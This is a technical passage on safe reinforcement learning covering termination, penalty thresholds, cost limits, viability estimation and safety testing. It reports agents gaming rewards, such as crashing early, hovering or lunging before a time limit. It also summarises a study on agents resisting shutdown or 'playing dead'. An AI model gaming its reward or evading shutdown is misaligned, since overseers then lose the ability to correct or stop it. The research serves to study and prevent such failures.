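The simulator often already determines whether failure ends an episode. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the standard walking tasks Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid can end early on a natural terminal condition, while HalfCheetah ends only at its limit of 1,000 steps. A half-cheetah that has flipped over can therefore keep earning reward for moving forward. Thomas and colleagues added a rule that ends the episode when the half-cheetah's head touches the ground.

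*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle course. The simulator keeps running after a violation, but the learner multiplies the value of everything that follows by

$$\alpha = \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i c_i\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the size of violation $i$ in that step and $\lambda$ sets the strictness. If each bad step has $\lambda \sum_i c_i = 0.1$, ten of them reduce the weight of later rewards to 37%. On its own, this factor deters violations only if the later rewards are positive on balance, since shrinking a negative future is a gain.

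### Time limits are not failures

Training episodes also end because time runs out. To estimate the value of a state, many algorithms add the reward for one step to the discounted estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues explain that the learner should skip the second term only when the environment itself ends the run:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.} \end{cases}$$

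For the robot that earns 1 per step, confusing the two kinds of ending has these effects:

| Event | Correct target | Target after the mix-up |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit arrives | $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$ | 1 |
| The robot fails | 1 | up to 100 |

The second error is more dangerous. The learner has no data on what follows a failure, so a neural network may give the failed state about the same value as neighbouring states, in which case the learned values include no penalty for crashing.

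The first error makes a safe policy look bad. A robot that stays in cell 2 of the walkway reaches the time limit in every episode, so if the logs count each ending as a failure, its estimated risk is 1. If the code attaches the failure penalty to the end-of-episode flag, it also penalizes the robot for surviving. When Pardo and colleagues handled the limit correctly, a simulated one-legged hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

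Some tasks end at a fixed time, and their state should include the time remaining. But an agent that knows the time may take risks near the end. With a limit of 300 steps, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the fall came too late to affect its return. If people will still rely on the robot after the limit, the analyst can count a run as failed when it ends in an irrecoverable state.

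### When an early crash pays

Designers often give a reward of −1 per step so that the agent finishes quickly. If a crash ends the episode, it also stops these penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four states. In the deterministic version, the agent can reach the goal in two steps, for a return of −2, or enter the unsafe state in one step, for a return of −1. The best policy is therefore to enter the unsafe state, unless the reward for entering it is below −2.

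The incentive to crash grows with the length of the task. Without discounting, an agent that is 100 steps from its goal and could crash in the next step avoids 99 step penalties by crashing.

Many simulated walkers avoid this problem with an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step before a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their test tasks because it partly encodes the safety goal in the task reward. An analyst comparing safety methods should do the same, or at least check how safe the agent is with the bonus alone. The bonus can also encourage the agent to do nothing. In *Viability of Future Actions*, some training settings produced a hopper that stood still and collected the bonus.

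### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a risky route pays 10 if it succeeds and fails with probability $q$, while a safe route always pays 8. Failure earns nothing except a penalty $C$. The agent prefers the safe route if

$$10(1 - q) - qC < 8, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad C > \frac{2}{q} - 10.$$

For $q = 0.01$ the penalty must exceed 190, and for $q = 0.001$ it must exceed 1,990. The required penalty grows as failure becomes rarer, and no single finite penalty is enough for every $q$ above zero.

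With a penalty of $C$, the agent takes the risky route whenever $q < 2/(10 + C)$, so the penalty acts as a risk limit. This limit changes with the reward. If the reward for the risky route rises from 10 to 12, a penalty of 190 allows a risk of almost 2% instead of 1%.

In a deterministic system, an action either leads to failure or does not, so tiny probabilities are not a problem. The remaining difficulty is delay, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes long after the mistake. Thomas and colleagues prove that the best policy avoids failure from every viable state if

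$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards and $H^*$ is the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable state and failure. The proof compares the best case after a mistake (the top reward until failure, then the penalty) with the worst case without one (the lowest reward forever).

In their model, the agent receives a penalty of $C$ at every step after failure, forever. If the episode ends at failure, the equivalent single penalty is $C/(1 - \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an analyst who copies $C$ from the formula and applies it once makes the penalty 100 times too small. The table gives both penalties for rewards between 0 and 1.

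| Longest delay $H^*$ (steps) | $C$, paid at every step | Single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

*Safe Value Functions* gives a more detailed threshold, also for deterministic systems. Every single penalty above

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}} \left[ R_U \, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T_f + 1}}{1 - \gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]$$

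makes the best policy safe, and that policy also earns as much as any safe policy can. $T_f$ is the longest delay before failure, and $R_U$ is the highest reward available outside the viability kernel. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for one that does. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value, over all viable states, that the best safe policy achieves.

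The two results differ on the walkway with a dry floor. The delay from cell 4 is one step, and Thomas and colleagues' bound comes to a penalty of 2 on the step into cell 5. The other formula gives a negative number, meaning no penalty is needed. This is correct, because the robot can safely earn 2 per step in cell 3 and gains nothing by falling. But the original walkway, with its oily floor, needs a penalty above 113. Neither formula covers random slides, so using either one there would give a penalty that is far too small.

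Nangue Tasse and colleagues do allow for chance, in tasks that have no discounting and always end. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible from every state. Their "Minmax penalty" is

$$\max\left\{-R_{\min},\; (R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \frac{D}{C_0}\right\}.$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability $C_0$ measures how much the choice of policy matters. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference in their chances of a safe ending from any one state. $C_0$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. (The comparison has to skip pairs that are equally safe, or $C_0$ would be zero.)

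If each route in the earlier example takes one step and rewards lie between 8 and 10, then $D = 1$ and $C_0 = 0.01$, so the formula gives a penalty of 200. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that this is the smallest penalty that keeps the best policy safe, but 195 is enough for these two routes. The formula is still a useful guide, because it shows that the penalty must grow as episodes get longer and as differences in risk get smaller.

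Nobody can compute $D$ and $C_0$ for a large problem, so their algorithm instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, the algorithm had far fewer collisions than an ordinary learner or two methods with a cost limit of zero, but it also earned less reward. The method covers only failures that end the episode.

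### The case against very large penalties

Although any penalty above a threshold works in theory, *Safe Value Functions* warns that a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble when a neural network estimates the values. The paper's proof does not cover such networks. In a small grid with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning.

A large penalty can also make the agent too cautious. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path that weaves 2.5 m to each side, although the vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre to be safe. They trained each method ten times and tested each trained agent in 1,000 episodes.

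| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Cost limit (SAC-Lag) | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| Cost limit (CPO) | 64.2% | 2.51 m |
| Safety filter with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m |

The high penalty worked, but the vehicle stayed much further from the path than safety required. The filter, Yun and colleagues' own method, changes each action just enough that a backup policy could still bring the vehicle to a region known to be safe. Unlike a penalty, it needs an accurate model of the dynamics. In a harder task with a quadrotor, the high penalty still allowed violations in about 0.1% of episodes.

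Some popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), also reward the policy for randomness, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. The best policy then gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. A larger penalty makes fatal actions rarer, and a higher temperature makes them more common. If the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, however, always taking the policy's most likely action is safe, so the analyst can deploy that deterministic version.

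The analyst should look at the reward before raising the penalty, because the reward affects how large the penalty must be. *Safe Value Functions* tests several rewards for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target point and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect it even when failure was already unavoidable. A reward that was reduced for high speed and for using the thruster required a penalty of 136.

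An analyst who has computed the viability kernel can also apply the penalty earlier, when the agent leaves the kernel instead of when it reaches $F$, so that the delay between the two no longer weakens the penalty. This changes only the training signal, not the failure set.

### Cost limits

A constrained MDP keeps damage out of the reward. Each step has a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$, and the learner solves

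$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost limit. If the only cost is 1, incurred once on entering the set of failure states $F$, this limits the risk of failure.

Cost limits handle an acceptable risk above zero better than penalties do. Suppose the analyst accepts a 0.5% chance of failure in the example with two routes, where the risky route fails 1% of the time. The best policy within that limit takes the risky route half the time and earns 8.95 on average. No penalty reliably produces this policy. The agent always takes the risky route if the penalty is below 190 and never takes it if the penalty is above 190. At exactly 190 the routes are equally good, so every mixture is optimal,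 including those that break the limit. *Safe Value Functions* uses a similar example to argue that penalties suit a risk limit of zero but not a positive one.

A cost limit is a weak safeguard because it restricts only an average. The average covers starting states as well as chance, so with a 1% limit on risk, a policy may fail every time from the worst 1% of starts. Many algorithms may also violate the limit while learning, as Vignola and colleagues point out, and may not meet it even afterwards.

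Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained five algorithms on three standard tasks with a cost limit of 25. Only three of the fifteen combinations of algorithm and task ended with an average cost below the limit, and the worst averaged 369. Each figure comes from three training runs, but most of the violations are too large to be noise.

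An average also doesn't show how the cost is distributed across episodes. Suppose two robots each complete 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and each step in contact with a person costs 1. One robot brushes against someone on five separate steps in every episode. The other has 99 clean episodes and one in which it pins someone to a wall for 500 steps. Both have an average cost of 5 per episode.

Eckel and colleagues propose a metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), that separates such cases. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the episode's length. It then takes the highest result in each batch of episodes and averages these over all batches. If all 100 episodes form one batch, the first robot scores 0.001 and the second 0.5.

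In one task, an agent must skirt a forbidden circle. The algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per training step, 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer.

EMCC measures how long a violation lasts, not how severe it is, so a fast collision that lasts one step scores lower than a long, gentle touch. It can also favour an unsafe policy that crosses a forbidden area quickly. In the circle task, TRPO-Lag crossed the forbidden area this way and had some of the lowest scores late in training, although its final policies exceeded the cost limit. An analyst should therefore report EMCC together with the average cost, and use separate limits for damage of different severity.

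Ending episodes early also distorts the cost per episode, because a robot that falls over on step 20 incurs no further cost. Eckel and colleagues observed this in a hopping task with a speed limit. Early in training, TRPO-Lag had lower costs per episode than another algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Cost per step is a fairer comparison when episode lengths differ.

### Absorbing states that the analyst wants

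Some absorbing states are successes. A drone that has delivered its parcel and landed can stay where it is, and the learner should treat this as a true termination. The same flag ends the episode after a landing or a crash, so the analyst needs a separate label to tell them apart. Rewards for staying active can also discourage the agent from finishing. If the drone receives a reward of 1 for each step in the air and 10 for landing, it collects more reward by hovering for as long as its battery allows.

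Shutdown is another ending that people may want. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study whether an agent resists being switched off, which they treat as a central form of power-seeking. They model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can never leave, such as those in which it has switched itself off or handed control to humans for the rest of the run. This meaning of "safe" is much narrower than "outside the failure set", because a robot working normally in cell 2 of the walkway is outside the failure set but has not shut down.

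The incentive that makes an early crash attractive can also make an agent shut down. Gunter and colleagues describe work by Martin and others in which every reward is negative except in an inescapable "death" state, where it is zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment heads for that state as soon as it can. This agent does not resist shutdown, but it also does no useful work.

A shutdown state can still cause harm. A drone that switches off in mid-air falls, and a robot arm that loses power may drop its load on someone. Gunter and colleagues let the analyst restrict the set, for example to states in which the agent has shut down without creating copies of itself elsewhere. For the drone, the set should contain only states in which it is on the ground with its rotors stopped.

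The analyst also has to check that the agent cannot leave a state modelled as absorbing. Gunter and colleagues say a policy is "playing dead" if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. They prove that if all nearly optimal policies in one model shut down soon, then nearly optimal policies in a sufficiently similar model do too, provided they do not play dead. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the model can make an agent that used to shut down keep running. For example, a computer that can wake itself on a timer should be modelled with a "sleeping" state that has an exit, not an absorbing "off" state.

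## Estimating and checking the division when the dynamics are unknown

The backward calculation from $F$ requires a list of the states that each action can lead to. Nobody has such a list for a helicopter in gusty air or a robot on rough ground, so the analyst has to estimate from data which states lead to failure. The most informative data are records of failures, which the analyst wants to prevent.

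### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

García and Fernández's method, PI-SRL, does not need recorded failures. It starts from a baseline policy that is safe but not very good, and stores the states it visits with the actions it takes there. A new state is known, and gets a risk of 0, if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored state. Otherwise it is unknown and gets a risk of 1.

To find better behaviour, the agent adds small random changes to its actions. If a change takes it into an unknown state, the baseline policy steers it back to known ones. Larger changes lead to more discoveries but also more damage.

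Many unknown states may be harmless, so this "risk" is not a probability of failure. The method also assumes that no known state is dangerous and that the baseline can recover from unknown states, but a distance cannot guarantee either. For example, in the gas turbine at fuel 0.75, a humming of 2.9 is viable and a humming of 3.0 is not. If the baseline has visited the first state and $\theta$ is 0.2, the second counts as known, although no policy can prevent failure from there. A distance of 0.2 is also a small change in humming but four full steps of the fuel valve, so the analyst should at least rescale the variables before measuring distances.

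### Labelling states by what an exploring agent runs into

Another approach lets the agent fail where failure does no harm, then applies what it learned to other environments. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) used a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle that moved up and down. The agent trained for 4,000 episodes with an exploration rate of 0.6, so most of its moves were random. A state counted as dangerous if the agent hit the obstacle within the next two steps.

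The team then trained a classifier to recognise such states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. Its accuracy was 0.92. Its F1 score was 0.83 when the agent learned by Q-learning and 0.77 when it learned by SARSA, a similar algorithm. The F1 score combines the share of dangerous states the classifier caught with the share of its warnings that were right.

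The classifier then monitored agents as they learned on three new 15-by-15 grids. When it signaled danger, a hand-written policy took over and made the agent either wait or move out of the obstacle's path. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision.

| Learner | Grid | Ordinary exploration | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
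| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| SARSA | 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| SARSA | 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SARSA | 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

Some of this improvement may come from the hand-written policy's extra option, because only that policy could stand still.

The labels record what an exploring agent ran into, including failures it could have avoided. Suppose the walkway robot explores by choosing among its three actions at random. About a third of its visits to cell 3 end in the drop within two steps, usually because it moves right, onto the ramp. Cell 3 therefore gets both labels, in proportions that depend on how often the robot moves right, even though cell 3 is viable and only cell 4 is irrecoverable.

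The short horizon causes the opposite mistake. A turbine at fuel 0.75 and humming 3.0 cannot avoid failure, but it takes five steps to fail with the fastest cut, so two-step labels would mark it as harmless.

Flagging cell 3 is useful in a warning system because a fallback policy can help only while the state is still viable. But an analyst who assumed the flagged states were irrecoverable would rule out cell 3 unnecessarily.

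### Learning how far away failure is

A yes-or-no label also omits how soon failure would occur. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict a probability distribution over the number of steps until failure. After each episode, they label every state with the number of actions the agent took from there before it failed. If the episode had no failure, the label is a fixed maximum, $H_s$. The agent receives the predicted distribution as an extra input, but the method does not restrict which states it may enter.

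Telling an agent how far it is from danger is meant to keep it from becoming too cautious. On a small simulated island, an agent that learned from penalties alone ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near its starting point. An agent that also received its distance from the water explored more widely and learned to reach the goal.

Mani and colleagues added their predictions to four existing algorithms and tested them on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. This reduced drops during training by 20 to 31% and increased the agents' reward. Even the best combination still dropped the pen about 4,600 times. That many failures is acceptable in a simulator but not when flying a real helicopter.

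The predictions use data from several policies the agent has tried, so they depend less on its current policy than labels from a single policy would. However, they do not show whether a failure was avoidable. If every recorded visit to a state ended in failure within five steps, the state may be irrecoverable, or every policy tried so far may have made the same mistake.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their model rates a state as safe when failure is unavoidable but many steps away. Time limits can cause a similar error. If an episode stops three steps after some state, that state gets the label $H_s$, even though failure might have come on the fourth step. The hopper that threw itself forward just before time ran out would get the same label. The analyst can avoid this error by leaving out the last $H_s$ states of episodes that reach the time limit.

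### Avoiding places where the model is uncertain

Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, trains its safety filter inside a learned model, so the filter makes its mistakes there. Seven neural networks learn from the same data to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to diverge where data are scarce, so the method treats them as reliable only where disagreement is low.

The filter then trains on simulated runs. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that stays outside $F$ and inside the trusted region. Entering $F$ or leaving the trusted region brings a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and ends the run. In effect, the method adds the uncertain region to $F$ and searches for the viability kernel of what remains. This is stricter than PI-SRL's rule, because the filter also learns to avoid familiar states from which the agent would inevitably reach unfamiliar ones.

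With the filter on, the agent collects 40,000 steps of real data per round. The new data enlarge the trusted region, so the next filter can be less restrictive. The analyst should exclude the uncertain region from the $F$ used for reporting, since visiting an unfamiliar state does no damage by itself.

The filter's value $Q$ gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps $T_F$ before the agent leaves the trusted, safe region:

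$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma\left(\frac{1 - (1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0 corresponds to an average of at least 69 steps, and a value of 90 to an average of at least 298. The bound holds only if $Q$ is accurate, and some runs can still be very short.

Eisele and colleagues trained Dyna-SAuR ten times on each of two tasks, CartPole and the two-legged walker. It had at least 100 times fewer training failures than any of the three methods they compared it with, and no CartPole run had more than one failure. Among the methods with safety mechanisms, it got the most reward on CartPole and tied for the most on the walker. A similar method without any safety mechanism got more reward on both tasks.

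These failure counts exclude the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs before its first filter can work, which is 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for the walker. Controllers that took a random action at every second step collected this data without safety constraints. The comparison is fair because the other methods got the same number of uncounted steps, but on a real robot, every fall in that phase would matter. Existing logs could replace the initial data if they cover enough different actions, but logs of routine operation may not, because a competent controller rarely takes bad actions.

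The method also assumes that agreement between the networks indicates accuracy. On CartPole, the team compared five successive models with the true simulator at 6,561 states on each of two slices through the state space, using 32 actions per state. Every prediction in the trusted region was within 0.01 of the truth, and the region was smaller than it needed to be. This is good evidence that single-step predictions are accurate on those slices, but small errors can still grow over many steps. The method limits this by cutting a simulated run short when its accumulated uncertainty gets too high.

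The table compares what the four methods need.

| Method | What it treats as dangerous | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL | States unlike those it has stored | A safe baseline policy |
| Entezami and colleagues | States from which an exploring agent soon failed | A practice area with similar dynamics and harmless failures, and a fallback policy |
| Mani and colleagues | No fixed set, only a distribution over steps to failure | Failures that the agent may safely experience |
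| Dyna-SAuR | $F$, uncertain regions and states that lead to either | Early data with varied actions |

None of these methods proves that a state is viable. Yun and colleagues can prove viability only because they know the dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown, the analyst has to test the estimate.

### Two kinds of error

A missed danger is a failure state or an irrecoverable state that the estimate classifies as viable. It can lead to a crash, because a filter that relies on the estimate will let the agent enter that state. A false alarm is a viable state that the estimate classifies as dangerous. False alarms reduce the agent's reward, and enough of them can cut it off from its goal. They can also be hard to correct, since an agent that never enters a state collects no evidence that the state is harmless.

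Accuracy treats both errors alike, which is misleading when danger is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test states (2%) are dangerous:

| | Always answers "viable" | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| False alarms | 0 of 9,800 | 294 of 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.9% |

The useless classifier has higher accuracy than the trained one, which misses 10% of dangerous states and raises false alarms in 3% of viable states. An analyst therefore needs to see those two error rates separately.

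Accuracy and F1 score together do not fully determine how many errors are missed dangerous states and how many are false alarms. Entezami and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 score of 0.83. If the F1 score refers to dangerous states, roughly 20 to 28% of their test states were dangerous, and the classifier may have missed anywhere from none to 29% of them.

Giving missed dangers more weight in a combined score is also not enough, so each critical error needs its own limit, as with the severity classes for aircraft. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on the most critical item. The paper is about software that reads bank statements and invoices, but its argument is general.

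The analyst should test the filter on states from the final policy's runs as well as on random states, because an error rate measured only on random states can greatly understate the rate on the states the agent visits. High-reward states are often close to dangerous ones, as at the end of the CartPole track, and a well-trained agent is likely to find any high-reward state that the filter wrongly permits.

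### How much a series of clean episodes proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ per episode, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 3,000 clean episodes, $U$ is about 0.1%. (*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives 2,995 as the exact minimum for that bound.) For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many episodes. Even 0.1% can be too high, because a delivery service that flies 1,000 trips a day could average one failure a day at that rate.

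Engineers call this zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to classifiers. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of dangerous states, the analyst must independently sample 299 dangerous states, and the classifier must catch them all. If 2% of states are dangerous, finding 299 by random sampling requires labelling about 15,000 states.

The bound requires independent episodes. Suppose the 3,000 episodes come from 30 maps with 100 runs on each, and the map alone determines whether the policy fails. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

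The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. The delivery drone that never failed in still air failed in almost half its runs in a 9 m/s wind. An analyst who wants a 0.1% bound at each of five wind speeds, with 95% confidence that all five hold, can require 99% confidence in each. This takes about 4,600 failure-free episodes per wind speed, or 23,000 in total.

A single failure raises the number of episodes needed for a bound of 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,740. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds, in a scenario with self-driving cars, that one more failure greatly increases the number of runs needed for the same confidence. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count of episodes without failure should restart from zero, because the policy is new.

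### Searching for failures

Running random episodes is a slow way to find rare failures. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for them instead. When an action has several possible outcomes, the program estimates how far each is from failure and favours the closest. If the closest is unclear, it can look several steps ahead. In most of the test problems with random outcomes, this search found many more failing runs than picking outcomes at random, though looking far ahead took much longer.

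*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) describes a search that keeps and modifies starting conditions that either reveal a weakness or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Keeping those that lead to unfamiliar sequences helps the search find new failures instead of repeating an old one, but measuring unfamiliarity takes a lot of computing.

Such a search is designed to pick unlucky outcomes, so the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate. The analyst needs random episodes to estimate the rate and a search to find out what goes wrong.

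A test run without a violation may also be weak evidence of safety. In *EAST*, Tian et al. (2026) introduced faults into simulations of AI-controlled machines. Of 1,600 runs, 699 violated a safety requirement, and 531 put the machine in the intended danger without a violation. The remaining 370, or 41% of the runs without a violation, never put the machine in the danger they were meant to test. To check the test itself, the team also did 1,600 runs without faults, which produced no false reports of a violation.

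### Tracing a failure back to a decision

The action that needs fixing often comes earlier than the last one before a crash. Jain and colleagues define a fault as a decision that takes the agent from a state where some policy could guarantee avoiding failure to one where no policy can. In this report's terms, a fault is an action that may lead out of the viability kernel. They call a state a bug if the agent's policy can fail from it but another policy would not.

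Suppose a turbine policy always keeps the fuel at its current level, and a run starts at fuel 0.75 and humming 1.4. Each step multiplies the humming by 1.5:

| Step | Humming | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | Viable |
| 1 | 2.10 | Viable |
| 2 | 3.15 | Irrecoverable |
| 3 | 4.73 | Irrecoverable |
| 4 | 7.09 | Irrecoverable |
| 5 | 10.63 | Failure |

The viable states at steps 0 and 1 are bugs. The fault is the decision at step 1, four steps before the failure, to keep the fuel at 0.75. Changing only the decision at step 4 would not prevent the failure.

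Jain and colleagues find faults by working backward along a failing run and testing whether each state is viable, reusing earlier results. They tested neural-network policies on problems that included sliding puzzles, a truck on a line and CartPole. Their best method found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A failing run may contain no fault, because it may start in an irrecoverable state.

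They also measure how many times the policy has to change its action. A state is $r$-safe if some policy avoids failure from it while departing from the original policy at most $r$ times in any run. From the turbine's state at step 1, avoiding failure takes five departures, each a cut in fuel. These bring the fuel to 0.50, where the original rule of keeping the fuel constant also keeps the humming constant. The state is therefore 5-safe but not 4-safe. A check limited to one departure would miss this bug, and in the experiments it missed a considerable share of the bugs.

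The viability test takes the most computation. TarjanSafe, the method that performed best for Jain and colleagues, searches for a safe policy by following one action at a time and backing up when it reaches a state where it finds no safe action. Schmalz and Jain (2026) prove in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that its running time can grow exponentially. In their example, a problem with 30 layers has 62 states, but TarjanSafe has to follow $2^{30}$ paths, about a billion.

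Working backward from every failure state takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but the method ran out of memory on the test problems because there were too many failure states. A new algorithm, iPI, starts with one policy and follows its possible outcomes. If every action in a state can lead to a state already marked unsafe, iPI marks that state unsafe too and looks for another action earlier in the run. It stops when the policy can no longer reach a marked state, or when it marks the starting state.

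iPI's worst-case time is polynomial. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier problems and exponentially faster at confirming viable states in a version of the game Flappy Bird. It decided almost all cases within a second, including some from problems with up to 80 variables. An analyst can therefore often check the states on one failing run even when the full viability kernel is far too large to compute.

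Both algorithms need a list of every possible outcome of each action, so an analyst who does not know the dynamics has to run the algorithms on a learned model. An algorithm may classify an irrecoverable state as viable if the model omits an outcome. It may also classify a viable state as irrecoverable, and attribute a failure to the wrong decision, if the model includes impossible outcomes.

A simulator that can restart from any state allows a rougher check. The analyst tries other policies from each state on the failing run. If one of them avoids failure in many repeated runs, the state is probably viable. If none does, the state may be irrecoverable, or the analyst may not have tried a policy that works.

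### Looking for harm outside the failure set

All these checks use $F$ to decide what counts as a failure, so they cannot detect damage that $F$ omits. For example, a drone could frighten horses on every flight and still pass every check. To find such damage, someone has to examine runs that never entered $F$, preferably someone who knows the place where the agent works and did not write the failure test.

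Part of this sample should be random. If reviewers find no harm in 300 randomly chosen runs, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of runs involve harm they would recognise. The rest of the sample should come from runs that look suspicious, such as those where an operator intervened, a part needed early repair or somebody complained.

When reviewers find harm that is visible in the state variables, the analyst adds the corresponding states to $F$. If the harm isn't visible in those variables, the analyst first needs to add a variable to the model or shorten its time step.

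Any of these changes can make previously viable states irrecoverable, so the analyst has to redo the estimate. The old clean episodes count toward the new bound only if their logs are detailed enough to apply the new test.

Reviewers should also look at runs that entered $F$ without harming anyone. The walker's height limit, for example, counts a high jump as a failure. Narrowing $F$ in such a case gives the agent more freedom without causing more damage, provided reviewers have checked more than a few landings, since a few could be safe by luck.
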